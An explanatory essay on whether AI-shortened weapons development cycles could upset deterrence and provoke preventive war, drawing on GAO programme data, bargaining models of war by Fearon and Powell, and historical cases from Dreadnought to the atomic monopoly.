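# Could AI-accelerated weapons development destabilise relations between states?

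## Which steps in developing a weapon could AI shorten?

AI-accelerated weapons development is the use of artificial intelligence to cut the time engineers need to design, test and improve a weapon. The software helps people in design offices, laboratories and test ranges, often years before a soldier uses the weapon. This differs from autonomous weapons, in which software selects targets during a battle. Developers design a weapon, build a version, test it, correct what failed and repeat these steps until the weapon is good enough to produce. This loop is the development cycle, and compression is a reduction in the calendar time it takes.

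Shortening weapons development matters to relations between states because of deterrence. A state deters a rival by convincing it that an attack would do the rival more harm than good, either because the attack would fail or because the retaliation would be unbearable. When deterrence works well on all sides, it produces strategic stability, in which rival states have little incentive to strike first or race for new arms. Among nuclear powers, stability depends heavily on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing an attack. Missile submarines provide much of this capability because they are hard to find and therefore hard to destroy.

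An attack is preemptive if the attacker believes its rival is about to strike, and preventive if the attacker expects no imminent strike but wants to stop the rival from becoming stronger. An attack on a rival's research programme would nearly always be preventive, although some writers on AI call both kinds "preemptive".

Some people fear three outcomes from using AI in weapons research. A new weapon or sensor might upset deterrence by exposing forces that a state had expected to survive an attack. A state that sees a rival pulling ahead might launch a preventive attack while it still can. Or one state might gain a decisive lead, an advantage large enough to impose its will on all its rivals with losses it is willing to accept.

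*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, uses submarines to illustrate the danger to deterrence. It explicitly assumes that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times faster. By 2040 the science would have made a century of progress at the earlier pace, and the US Navy would still not have sent out the last of its twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines. The tenfold figure applies to knowledge, however. To hunt submarines with that knowledge, a navy would have to build the sensors, show that they work at sea and produce them in quantity, and AI would not speed up all of those steps equally.

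### From requirement to production

Major US weapons programmes take an average of just over 12 years from start to first usable delivery, according to the *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The 43 programmes that have already made that delivery took about 11 years.

The Long Range Standoff missile (LRSO), a nuclear-armed cruise missile for bombers, is an example of how such years are spent. It will replace a missile that entered service in 1986. The table's earliest dates come from two U.S. Air Force budget papers, *Long Range Standoff Weapon* for fiscal 2016 and its update two years later. The middle dates come from the Department of Defense's *Modernized Selected Acquisition Report* (2023) on the missile, and the latest from GAO.

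| Stage of the LRSO programme | Dates | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement and concept | under way in fiscal 2014, complete in fiscal 2017 | about 3 years or more |
| Maturing the technology | 2017 to 2021 | 4 years |
| Detailed design, up to the critical design review | July 2021 to February 2023 | about 20 months |
| Prototypes, ground tests and release tests from a bomber | February 2023 to October 2024 | about 20 months |
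| Developmental flight tests | October 2024 to September 2027 (planned) | about 3 years |
| Production decision to first operational missiles | 2027 to November 2030 (planned) | about 3 years |

The programme's stages took more than 16 years in total. Detailed design, where computing helps most directly, took less than two of those years. If engineers had done it ten times faster and nothing else had changed, the programme would have been about a year and a half shorter. This somewhat understates the possible gain, since engineers also design and simulate during the earlier stages.

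In the concept stage, officials decide what the weapon must do and engineers sketch ways to do it. Generative models let a team produce and screen far more candidate designs than it could draw by hand, but commanders and budget officials still have to agree on one. GAO faults the Pentagon for fixing programmes' requirements years in advance and building to them, which risks delivering something obsolete. Better design tools would not change that practice.

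Maturing a technology means showing that a new engine, coating or guidance part works outside the laboratory. At this stage, AI can help search for materials. Microsoft's *Accelerating scientific discovery with Azure Quantum* (2023) claims a 500,000-fold speed-up for some chemistry simulations, or a year's work in a minute. Microsoft's *Empowering every scientist with AI-augmented scientific discovery* advertises software that proposes new molecules for a chosen use. These are a vendor's claims, and developers still have to make the material, shape it into a part and test how it behaves after years in storage.

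Of 40 programmes that entered the Pentagon's fast-track route between 2018 and 2025, the US Government Accountability Office counted 18 that began with immature technologies, and it attributes many of their delays to this. The F-15EX fighter began with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. A state can therefore develop weapons considerably faster without AI by starting with technologies that already work.

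During detailed design, engineers simulate airflow, heat and stress, and a single run can take hours or days. A neural network trained on past runs can approximate the results almost instantly, so the team can try thousands of variants. The approximations are most reliable for designs similar to those in the training data. For a shape or material unlike any in that data, the team still needs the full simulation and, eventually, a physical test.

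AI could also speed up coding, but writing the code may not be the slow part. Only about 18 percent of the software for Sentinel, the US Air Force's next intercontinental missile, has been written. The number of lines has hardly changed since late 2024 because, officials told GAO, the team turned to working out the software requirements first. More code than the programme had projected also needs nuclear certification, the formal approval for software in a nuclear weapon system, so writing code faster could well leave more of it waiting for approval.

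The weapon must then be flight-tested. At the time of GAO's review, the LRSO had made nine developmental flights and had 27 to go before September 2027, which requires a much quicker pace than the programme has managed so far. The missile's entry into service was delayed by four months, mainly because the old aircraft that support the tests were too often unfit to fly. AI could help a test team choose the most informative next flight, read the data sooner and propose a correction, but it would not have made those aircraft fit to fly, and a corrected part would still need a new test.

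The T-7A, a US Air Force training jet, comes close to a natural experiment, although its designers used digital engineering that predates the current generation of AI. Boeing built the aircraft around a detailed computer model, and Aviation Week reported that workers joined the prototype's fuselage sections in 30 minutes, a job that normally takes 24 hours. Two prototypes were complete by late 2016, according to GAO's *Advanced Pilot Trainer*. The escape system took longer to test. Defense One (2023) reported that more than 15 months passed between a sled test in late 2021 and the next successful one. The Air Force delayed entry into service by three years to 2027, which The War Zone's *T-7A Delays Compound Pilot Shortage, Expose Digital Engineering Pitfalls* puts at almost 11 years after the prototype first flew. GAO now doesn't expect most developmental testing to end until April 2028.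 It lists a shortage of spare parts, problems with maintenance staff, late software and extra engineering analysis among the causes. Better design software might have helped with the last two.

Certification, production and tight budgets also cause delays. The new presidential aircraft, a modified Boeing 747, needs 80 plans for demonstrating that it is airworthy, and the Air Force had approved seven by October 2025. The US Army and Navy paused production of a hypersonic missile they share until a test succeeded, which created a bottleneck at the factory. The Army's first battery is more than two years behind its original goal. Air Force leaders stretched production of the LRSO nuclear cruise missile by a year because near-term budgets were tight.

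A state in a hurry could test less, but the US Army's experience with an augmented-reality headset is discouraging. The Army produced almost 10,000 units in two versions and never ran an operational test on the second. Soldiers found the headsets hard to wear and no better than their existing equipment, and the whole stock will stay in storage. A government at war might accept more failures than a peacetime one does, so the length of testing is partly a choice. These cases also all involve very expensive American systems. A small drone has far fewer tests to pass, and design and software probably take up a larger share of its development cycle.

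### A ten-year programme

An invented programme makes the arithmetic plain. It lasts ten years: three of design, four of testing and rework, and three of preparing production, with no overlap. If AI makes design *s* times faster and testing *r* times faster, the total in years is

T = 3/*s* + 4/*r* + 3

If design becomes ten times faster and testing is unchanged, T = 0.3 + 4 + 3 = 7.3 years, which shortens the whole programme by only 27 percent. Halving the testing time alone would save almost as much (2 years compared with 2.7), and doing both gives T = 0.3 + 2 + 3 = 5.3 years. If design took no time but testing was unchanged, the programme would still take seven years. Once design takes only a few months, the slowest remaining stage sets the limit. Computer engineers call this reasoning Amdahl's law.

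The formula is too simple because it treats the stages as independent. Good simulation can catch faults before they reach the test range, and each fault caught early removes a round of rework, so better design tools might also shorten the four years of testing. This is probably the best argument for expecting AI in design to save more than 2.7 years. But a team that produces designs faster than the range can test them only builds up a backlog. Managers can also overlap the stages, as the T-7A programme does by planning to start production long before testing ends, though GAO warns that heavy overlap often brings cost overruns and delays.

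### Does AI speed up science itself?

The effects described so far don't depend on new scientific discoveries. AI could have a much larger effect if it sped up discovery. Pruet and colleagues quote two opposing views on this to illustrate what national leaders are hearing.

The Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor argue in their July 2025 essay *Could AI slow science?* that AI might let researchers get better predictions from incorrect theories and so keep those theories for longer. In the extreme case, a field would be "stuck in an intellectual rut" while its predictions kept improving. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, has set his company the goal of fitting 250 years of advances in chemistry and materials science into 25.

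Narayanan and Kapoor describe something that might happen under a condition, and Nadella was stating a goal, so neither statement is a measurement. Nadella was announcing a product, according to Microsoft's *Azure Quantum Elements aims to compress 250 years of chemistry*, and the plan behind his goal included quantum supercomputing that was not yet available to customers.

Sceptics also point out that science has become less productive as the number of papers has grown, and that current models have basic weaknesses. Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, sees a repeat of an older pattern, in which a new technology failed to raise productivity as its champions had predicted. Optimists expect the big gains to come when AI systems can combine findings from separate fields, recheck existing results continuously and run hypothesis, experiment and evaluation as one automated process.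 They can cite early successes, such as models that predict the outcomes of experiments better than earlier methods or people did. Pruet and colleagues at OpenAI, which has an interest in this conclusion, judge that the case for a substantial effect is getting stronger, but they concede that there are "very few measurements" of AI's impact on science and no sound way to project it.

The disagreement is narrower for weapons because many programmes refine a familiar kind of missile or aircraft within well-established physics, where better prediction is what engineers want. Even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about science, a state could still design its next cruise missile faster. Their doubt applies more strongly to weapons that depend on a discovery nobody has made yet, such as a sensor that reliably finds submarines. Nadella's goal amounts to a tenfold acceleration, the same factor as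 in the ten-year programme. If he achieved it, new materials might reach designers ten times as often, but the first missile to use one could still take 7.3 years.

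## Why might faster weapons development lead to war?

If AI did cut a ten-year development cycle to seven or five years, rivals would have less time to respond, but that alone wouldn't give anyone a reason to start a war. Even the winner of a war loses lives and money, and a state that feels threatened could demand concessions instead of fighting for them.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) argues that the central puzzle about war is why it keeps happening when it is so costly. Suppose two states dispute something worth 100. Each has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20 of the 100, so each can expect 40 on average from fighting. Both would do better with any division that gives each of them more than 40. An explanation of war between rational leaders therefore has to show what stopped them from agreeing on such a division. Fearon accepts that some leaders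 are irrational and that others escape the costs of the wars they order, but he sets both cases aside to ask why rational leaders who do bear the costs might still fight.

Fearon finds two main obstacles to a peaceful deal. The first is that states hide facts about their strength and have reasons to lie about it, so they may misjudge what the other side would accept. The second is the commitment problem, in which states may know exactly which deal would suit both and still fail to make it, because one of them would later break it and no higher authority could prevent that. Faster weapons development bears most directly on this second obstacle. Fearon finds disputes over indivisible things less convincing as a cause of war. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, argues that these are commitment problems too, because the two states could draw lots for the prize, with odds that match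 their chances in battle, and avoid the destruction of a war if each could trust the other to honour the result.

### The commitment problem

A state whose power is growing wants to avoid an attack while it is still weak. It can offer its rival generous terms and promise to keep to them. But both sides know that once it is stronger, it could get better terms by threatening to fight. The rival therefore has little trust in the promise and may attack while its chances are still good.

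The declining state may go to war even if it does not expect to be attacked later. Fearon argues that it "fears the peace it will have to accept" once its rival has grown stronger. His example is the 1991 war over Kuwait. Iraq would not have invaded the United States even if it had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, but controlling so much oil would have given it great bargaining power over the United States. Levy, another scholar of preventive war, puts more weight on the fear of having to fight later under worse conditions. If Fearon is right, a state could feel threatened by a rival's new missile even if it was sure the rival would never fire it.

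The problem can arise even when both states know each other's motives perfectly, so reassurance about intentions does little to help. Before 1914, German leaders feared the growth of Russian military power. Russia could have promised restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too plainly unenforceable to be worth making. He claims only that this fear probably made Berlin more willing to risk war, not that it caused the First World War by itself.

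### A condition for attack

Powell's version of the model shows how large a shift in power has to be. Two states divide a stake that yields one unit of benefit a year. The declining state makes the offers, and the winner of a war keeps the whole stake for good. Four quantities matter:

- p1 is the rising state's chance of winning a war now.
- p2 is its chance from next year on.
- δ is the weight that both states put on next year. If δ is 0.95, a benefit next year counts for 95 percent of the same benefit today.
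- d is the share of the stake that war destroys.

With these weights the whole stream of benefits is worth 1/(1 − δ) today, or 20 units if δ is 0.95. If the declining state attacks now, it wins with probability 1 − p1 and keeps what the war has left. Its expected payoff is

(1 − p1)(1 − d)/(1 − δ)

If it waits, the most it can get this year is the whole stake, worth 1. From next year on it must leave the rising state as much as that state could win by fighting, which is p2(1 − d) a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most

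1 + δ[1 − p2(1 − d)]/(1 − δ)

The declining state attacks if the payoff from war is larger. Multiplying both expressions by 1 − δ turns the comparison into (1 − p1)(1 − d) > 1 − δ·p2(1 − d). Dividing by 1 − d and rearranging gives

δ·p2 − p1 > d/(1 − d)

The left side measures how much strength the rising state gains by waiting, and the right side measures how much war destroys relative to what it leaves intact.

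If a rising state has an even chance of winning a war today and a 90 percent chance from next year, its declining rival may do better by attacking now. Assume that war destroys a fifth of the stake and that a benefit is worth 5 percent less if it comes a year later (δ = 0.95). The condition for war then holds, because 0.95 × 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.355 exceeds 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. The declining state attacks because it expects 8 times the stake's yearly value from war and at most 6.32 times from waiting.

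The rising state would be willing to make up the difference of 1.68, since peace on those terms would bring it 13.68 and war only 8. But it can hand over no more than one year's benefits this year, and the figure of 6.32 already includes them. It would have to hand over the rest later, when it could get more by fighting than by keeping its word. With the other values unchanged, peace would hold if the rising state's chance of winning a war next year were no higher than about 79 percent, or if war destroyed more than about 26 percent of the stake.

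### How fast does power have to shift?

The same rise from 50 to 90 percent is much less dangerous if it takes longer. For a gradual shift, the calculation has to cover every future year. The result for each year is the rising state's chance in that year, multiplied by δ once for each year of waiting, minus its chance today. The calculation uses the largest of these results. The table applies it to a rise in equal yearly steps, with the same threshold of 0.25.

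| Years over which the rise is spread | Largest discounted gain from waiting | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.355 | war |
| 2 | 0.312 | war |
| 3 | 0.272 | war |
| 4 | 0.233 | peace |
| 5 | 0.196 | peace |
| 10 | 0.045 | peace |

In this example, a cut from ten years to five would not cause a war, but a cut from four years to three would. The exact boundary depends on invented numbers, but there is a boundary, and the danger of a given cut depends on which side of it the states started on.

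The three-year row also illustrates Krainin's (2015) finding that relatively slow but persistent shifts can cause preventive war, sometimes after a delay. A state that looked one year ahead would see a gain of only 0.10 and conclude that it was safe, but the gain over all three years is large enough for war. Governments that worry only about sudden breakthroughs could therefore miss a danger that builds through a series of improvements.

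The table counts the years over which power shifts, which can differ from the years spent developing a weapon. If a state worked on a weapon for ten years and then fielded it everywhere at once, its power would jump in a single year. Cutting the work to five years would make the jump come sooner but no more steeply. In either case, a rival in the model that knew when the weapon would be ready would keep the peace until the year before, then attack.

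Faster development is more dangerous when it brings weapons into service sooner, or when several generations follow in quick succession. Slow production of large hardware, such as the LRSO cruise missile, therefore helps keep relations stable. If AI speeds up design but not production, rivals will still see power shift gradually. Software may be an exception, because an update could improve thousands of existing weapons within weeks.

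A rising state could also deliberately slow its rise. Fearon points out that it may gain by limiting its new strength, since this can spare it an attack. This is how he interprets the old European practice of "compensation", in which a state that gained territory sometimes let its rivals gain some too. In the example, a rising state that stretched its three-year rise to four years would get about 11.7 units from peace instead of 8 from war. However, the slowdown is just another promise unless the rival can check the slower pace and the rising state cannot speed up again at will.

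### When war costs too much

If war would destroy half the stake, the right side of the condition becomes 0.5/0.5 = 1. The left side is always below 1, because p2 cannot exceed 1 and δ is less than 1. So no shift in power is large enough to justify an attack, even if the declining state faces certain defeat next year. This is the formal case for nuclear deterrence. If war would destroy most of what the two sides are fighting over, neither should start one to stop the other from growing stronger.

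The argument assumes that the destruction is equally high whoever strikes first. A weapon that let one state destroy its rival's nuclear forces before they could be used would lower the expected destruction for the attacker, perhaps to well below a half. This makes research that threatens second-strike capability dangerous, regardless of its effect on who would win a conventional war. The model also treats war as all or nothing. A raid on one laboratory might destroy very little, and the deterrent is the risk that the victim escalates.

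New weapons can also increase the reward for striking first. Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who would both rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can trust the other's promise of peace. Powell shows that the same condition applies here, because a state that holds back gives its rival the advantage. If war destroys a fifth of what the states are fighting over, peace breaks down between sufficiently patient states once striking first instead of second raises a state's chance of winning by more than 25 percentage points, for example from 37 to 63 percent.

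An advantage in striking first would give states a preemptive motive for war, but there is little sign that this motive often causes war by itself. Fearon notes that even in July 1914, when European leaders apparently held extreme views about the value of striking first, they did not reason that one side would attack regardless of any deal they made. He thinks it more likely that such advantages leave fewer deals that both sides would keep, which makes other causes of war more dangerous.

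Powell describes another motive for war that doesn't require a shift in power. Deterrence costs money every year, and a state may come to think that one war would be cheaper than an endless build-up. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state that the cost of staying ahead of the Soviet Union, if it continued indefinitely, might "either drive us to war" or lead to dictatorship. With a discount factor of δ = 0.95, spending one unit every year for ever is equivalent to spending 20 units today. Faster development could raise this burden by making each generation of weapons obsolete sooner. It could also reduce the burden if AI makes design much cheaper, and nobody has good figures on which effect would be larger.

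### What rivals can see

The argument so far assumes that both states can see a power shift coming. Shifts that come from economic growth are hard to hide, but Debs and Monteiro (2014) point out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid ones come from military investment, which a government chooses to make. In their model, peace prevails if rivals can observe this investment perfectly, because a state that knows its programme would provoke an attack doesn't start it. If rivals may fail to detect the investment, the state is tempted to develop the weapon in secret and reveal it only when it is finished. Knowing this, a rival may attack without conclusive evidence, so even a state with no such programme could be attacked.

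AI could make hidden weapons programmes harder to detect, because design work on computers leaves fewer traces than construction or testing, and a shorter programme gives rivals less time to notice it. Suppose, for illustration, that an intelligence service has a one-in-five chance each year of discovering a hidden programme. It would have an 89 percent chance of discovering a ten-year programme, but only a 67 percent chance of discovering a five-year one. However, missiles still need flight tests before anyone can rely on them, and these are hard to conceal, so the stage that AI shortens least can also warn rivals.

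Even a rival that knows about a programme has to guess whether it will succeed. *Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe, 2012) models the spread of new military technologies. In the model, when one side already has the weapon, war is more likely if the shift in power from the other side getting it would be large, likely and durable. When neither side has it, asymmetry between them is an important factor, for example if one is more likely to get it. On this account, AI tools that speed up both rivals equally are less dangerous than tools that only one of them has.

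In the earlier example, the declining state's decision to attack can depend on how likely it thinks the new weapon is to arrive. Suppose the weapon will either arrive next year, raising the rising state's chance of winning from 50 to 90 percent, or never arrive. If the declining state puts the probability of arrival at 60 percent, the rising state's expected chance of winning is 74 percent and the left side of the condition is 0.203, so the declining state waits. If it puts the probability at 80 percent, the left side is 0.279 and it attacks. The tipping point is about 72 percent. Since researchers have very few measurements of how AI affects the pace of science, two competent teams of analysts could easily reach estimates on opposite sides of that point. An error in either direction is harmful, but an exaggerated forecast could start a war over a weapon that would never have worked.

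A leading state faces the same calculation when its rival is about to catch up. If the rival's chance of winning will rise from 10 to 50 percent next year, the discounted gain is 0.95 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.375, well above the threshold. A state with a temporary lead may therefore be tempted to attack before it loses that lead.

Rival states often cannot simply tell each other how strong they are, and Fearon's account of the war between Russia and Japan in 1904 suggests why. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win. The Japanese chief of staff, who had better information, including a clear picture of Russian weaknesses in the region, put his side's chances at fifty-fifty if it attacked immediately. Japan was willing to compromise and might have got better terms by convincing Russia of its strength. But Russia had no reason to believe announcements alone, and explaining the plan of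 attack would have helped Russia to defeat it. A state with a secret new weapon has a similar difficulty, because a convincing demonstration may teach the rival how to counter it.

### The security dilemma

Another argument starts from states' mistrust of each other's motives. In a security dilemma, steps that one state takes to make itself safer make another less safe, even if neither wants to attack. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the best-known treatment of the idea, Robert Jervis argues that the dilemma is worst when attack is easier than defence and states can't tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. AI design tools make offensive and defensive weapons harder to tell apart, since the same software can help engineers improve an interceptor or the missile it is meant to stop.

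Fearon agrees that the dilemma may well foster arms races, but he denies that it explains war without further argument. Suppose one state arms and frightens another into attacking. If the first state foresaw the attack, it could have offered a deal, and if it did not, the two could have cleared up the mistake by talking. The dilemma leads to war between rational states only where hidden information or a commitment problem prevents these solutions. Jervis, in *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, argues that any theory of arms control must rest on a theory of what causes war. Inspections and visibly defensive forces can help a good deal if the problem is doubt about motives, but if it is a coming shift in power, states have to limit or slow the shift itself.

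In a later model of arming, Fearon shows how a race between two equal states can end peacefully. They build up until neither could gain enough from a sudden, single-period increase in arming, or "break-out", to make an attack worthwhile. If they expect the build-up to cost more than it is worth, they fight at the start. Peace is more likely when technology favours defence and when the states care less about conquest. Faster development would presumably let a state achieve more in one break-out, so both would need larger forces to deter an attack, and building up would look less attractive compared with war.

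Glaser's *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?* distinguishes arms races that states need for their security from those that suit their circumstances badly. When a state faces a real threat, arming may be its best policy even if it provokes a war. A race makes war unnecessarily likely when a state would have been safer with restraint. By this standard, before a government adopts AI in weapons research because a rival has, it should ask whether the rival's faster research threatens anything it needs to protect.

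### Are races in quality safer?

The main reply to these fears predates all of the formal models. Huntington (1958) argued in *Arms Races* that a race is less likely to end in war if the two sides compete in the quality of their weapons than if they compete in numbers. He thought competition in quality tends to bring rivals to parity, because a new type of weapon can make older stocks obsolete and give the weaker side a fresh start. He even thought that a qualitative race might be a very desirable form of competition between the United States and the Soviet Union, at least compared with limited wars. He also expected long races to be safer than short ones.

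He listed 13 arms races since 1840 as evidence. When the Federation of American Scientists reprinted the article in 1987, its editor judged the type and outcome of each race. In six, the rivals competed only in quantity, and four of these ended in war. The other seven involved quality, alone or together with quantity, and only the air race between Britain and Germany in the 1930s ended in war. This count treats the US–Soviet race as having ended peacefully.

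The contrast is striking but rests on very few events. Four of the five races that ended in war ended in the Second World War, and the fifth ended in the First World War. The naval race between Britain and Germany is listed as petering out in 1912, though the two countries were at war two years later. The evidence on length is no stronger. The races that ended in war lasted about five years on average and those that petered out lasted about twenty, but a race that leads to war is short partly because the war ends it.

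Huntington's argument also depends on pace, because parity comes about if the side that is behind can catch up before the leader turns its advantage into power. If AI helped the leader field a second new weapon before its rival had answered the first, the race would still produce the kind of shift that is dangerous in Powell's model, even though the race would be qualitative. If AI helped the follower more, parity would come sooner. Huntington saw danger both when the challenged state first responds and when it makes a late effort to recover a position it has lost. In the second case, the challenger sees its gains slipping away, which gives it a commitment problem too.

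Later statistical work has dealt mostly with arms races in general. In 1979 Michael Wallace reported that 23 of 28 serious disputes between major powers in an arms race had ended in war, compared with 3 of 71 disputes without one. Critics objected that he had counted the world wars many times, once for each pair of states. Paul Diehl used a different measure in 1983 and found that only about a quarter of disputes that followed a mutual build-up became wars. Susan Sample's studies from the late 1990s onwards supported a link between build-ups and war before 1945 but found little sign of one afterwards. The model predicts this later pattern if nuclear weapons have made war too destructive to be worth starting, though other changes after 1945 could also explain it.

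These studies measured arms races mainly by growth in military spending, so they can't show whether races in quality are safer. *Introducing the COW Arms Technology Data, 1816–2023* (2026) provides better data by recording when every state adopted each of 31 important arms technologies, from small arms to ballistic missiles. Researchers could use these data to compare how quickly rivals matched each other's weapons with how often they fought. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* shows that testing the commitment problem would also require a measure of the shifts in power that leaders expected, which may be quite different from those historians can observe. An adoption date shows when a weapon entered service, but a rival deciding whether to attack would have had to rely on a forecast made years earlier.

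## What happened when new weapons surprised rivals?

If a coming shift in power tempts states to attack, war plans should appear around the time important new weapons arrive. Four weapons of the twentieth century gave one great power a clear lead over its main rival. The two sides never fought each other while the lead lasted, but in two cases officials in the leading state argued for an attack. These cases can show how leaders reasoned but not how often new weapons lead to war, because there are only four and they are famous for the alarm they caused.

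| Weapon | First state | Rival | Lead | Was force considered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | Britain, in service December 1906 | Germany, in service October 1909 | almost 3 years | An admiral proposed it and the king refused |
| Atomic bomb | United States, tested July 1945 | Soviet Union, tested August 1949 | 4 years | US officials debated preventive war until 1954 |
| Intercontinental missile | Soviet Union, tested August 1957 | United States, tested at full range November 1958 | 15 months | No known plan to attack because of the missile |
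| Multiple-warhead missile | United States, tested August 1968 | Soviet Union, tested 1973 | about 5 years | No known plan to attack because of the missile |

### A battleship that outdated its own fleet

Britain built HMS *Dreadnought* in little more than a year, when a battleship usually took about three. The ship carried ten heavy guns instead of the usual four, and steam turbines made it faster than any other battleship. Every older battleship lost much of its military value, and because Britain had about twice as many of them as Germany, critics accused the Royal Navy of throwing away its own advantage. Defenders of Admiral John Fisher, who had championed the ship, replied that other navies would soon have built one anyway. The United States had indeed approved two similar ships in 1905.

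Germany began no new battleship in 1906 while its designers worked on an answer to Britain's HMS Dreadnought. It then built fast, and in 1908 it raised its programme to four large ships a year. The slowest part of its response was widening the Kiel Canal, which let German warships move between the Baltic and the North Sea but was too narrow for the new ships. The work took until the summer of 1914. In December 1912 Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the German naval programme, asked the Kaiser to put off any war for 18 months, partly because the canal was unfinished.

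Fisher suggested to King Edward VII more than once that the Royal Navy should destroy the German fleet in harbour before it grew too strong. The king told him he must be mad. Germans feared such a raid, and a rumour that Fisher was coming caused a panic in Kiel early in 1907. Fisher was reasoning as a state might when it is losing its lead. But he first raised the idea in 1904, before *Dreadnought* was built, so he was responding to the growth of the German navy rather than to the new ship.

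### Four years of atomic monopoly

American experts disagreed about how long the United States would remain the only state with atomic bombs. In 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed US wartime science, warned that a capable country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, thought the Soviet Union might need up to twenty. By July 1949 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) considered mid-1950 the earliest possible date for a Soviet bomb and mid-1953 the most probable.

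The Soviet Union, with some help from spies, tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. A US aircraft picked up the fallout a few days later, but on 20 September the CIA was still circulating its old estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb. A president who relied on those estimates to attack just before the US monopoly ended would have been one to four years too late.

The US atomic monopoly also brought only limited power. It did not stop the Soviet Union from blockading Berlin in 1948. In May 1949 a committee of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the most senior US officers, concluded that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would not defeat the country.

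Gentile, who studied US military planning after the war, found that the idea of preventive war still became widespread, although leaders often expressed it cryptically because Americans liked to think they never struck first. In August 1950 the Navy Secretary, Francis Matthews, publicly called for a war to secure peace, and the government disowned him. A few days later the Air Force suspended the head of its war college for similar remarks.

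Official US strategy rejected preventive war. Paul Nitze, a State Department official, led the team that wrote NSC-68, the main US strategy paper of 1950. According to *America's Cold Warrior*, he thought war considerably more likely than it had been the previous autumn. The paper warned that the Soviet Union might have 200 bombs by 1954, and it called for rearmament.

The historian Marc Trachtenberg argues in *A "Wasting Asset"* (1988/89) that worry about this closing window was widespread in US strategic thinking from 1949 to 1954. In 1954 a study group working for the Joint Chiefs suggested that the United States consider deliberately starting a war before Soviet hydrogen bombs became a serious danger. The Army's chief of staff objected on moral grounds. President Eisenhower, who had raised the question himself a year earlier, approved a policy that ruled out preventive war.

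Moral objections were probably not the only reason for American restraint. Power shifted more slowly than the date of the Soviet test suggests. In June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to carry them, while Soviet bombers could reach America only on one-way missions. The bargaining model predicts peace when a shift in power is spread over enough years and the losses from war would be large enough. The case fits that prediction, but it also fits the simpler explanation that American leaders found preventive war repugnant.

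### The missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental missile, and on 4 October it used a rocket of the same type to launch Sputnik, the first satellite. The United States launched its own satellite within four months. By early 1960 each side had only a handful of missiles ready to fire, so the Soviet lead in testing had disappeared before it produced a larger missile force. The Soviet missile was huge and needed an elaborate launch site, which made it a poor weapon to build in large numbers.

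US intelligence overestimated the Soviet missile force. In August 1958 it judged that the Soviet Union could have 500 intercontinental missiles by 1961 or 1962, but in September 1961, with the help of satellite photographs, it counted between 10 and 25 launchers. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had encouraged the error by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

By then the United States had expanded its own missile programmes and arranged to station shorter-range missiles in Italy and Turkey, which created a real gap in its favour. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly to close that gap, though historians disagree about how much this mattered to him compared with protecting Cuba. Kennedy's advisers seriously considered air strikes before he chose a blockade. A mistaken forecast had helped to produce the most dangerous crisis of the period, five years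 after the original surprise.

### Multiple warheads

In 1970, the United States put into service a missile with several warheads that could each hit a different target, known as a MIRV. It had developed the missile partly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. In 1972, the two governments limited their numbers of launchers but not of warheads, despite earlier proposals to ban tests of the new missiles.

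The Soviet Union then fitted the technology to bigger missiles, the largest of which could carry up to ten warheads. If an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo, it must use two single-warhead missiles for each missile it destroys, whereas one ten-warhead missile can destroy five. By the late 1970s American officials feared that a Soviet first strike could wipe out most US land-based missiles. Henry Kissinger, who had shaped the policy as national security adviser, said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about what a world of such missiles would mean.

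Submarines kept the American second-strike capability safe throughout, which is a plausible reason the worry never became a crisis. As with *Dreadnought*, the state that introduced the weapon had more to lose once its rival copied it. A government that expects AI to give it a new weapon first would need to consider how it would fare once both sides had it.

### Why some weapons are shown and others hidden

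A secret weapon can't deter a rival, but revealing it may help the rival find a way to defeat it. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long study how states handle this trade-off in long peacetime competitions. They find that a state is more likely to reveal a secret capability when it could duplicate that capability, so that losing the secret would do less harm, and when it doubts that its rival could find a countermeasure.

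Governments can also choose when to reveal a new weapon. Mahnken's *Selective Disclosure* examines how the United States revealed new aircraft, including the F-117 and B-2 stealth planes, to gain an advantage over its rivals. The F-117 entered service in 1983, but the Air Force did not acknowledge it until 1988.

On Green and Long's account, faster development could make states either more or less secretive about their weapons. A state that could replace an exposed weapon within two years would have less reason to hide it. But if its rival could develop a countermeasure just as quickly, secrecy would become more valuable. The second effect is more worrying because rivals who can't see each other's strength are more likely to misjudge it. Secrecy also distorts the historical record, which contains few weapons that stayed secret and never caused a visible crisis.

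### The United States and China's bomb

States have gone further against weapons that a rival had not yet finished. The fullest record of a debate over whether to attack such a weapon concerns China's first atomic bomb. In *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"*, Burr and Richelson (2000) reconstruct that debate from declassified US documents. President Kennedy thought a Chinese test might be the worst event of the 1960s, and he mused aloud about sending an "anonymous airplane" to destroy China's nuclear facilities.

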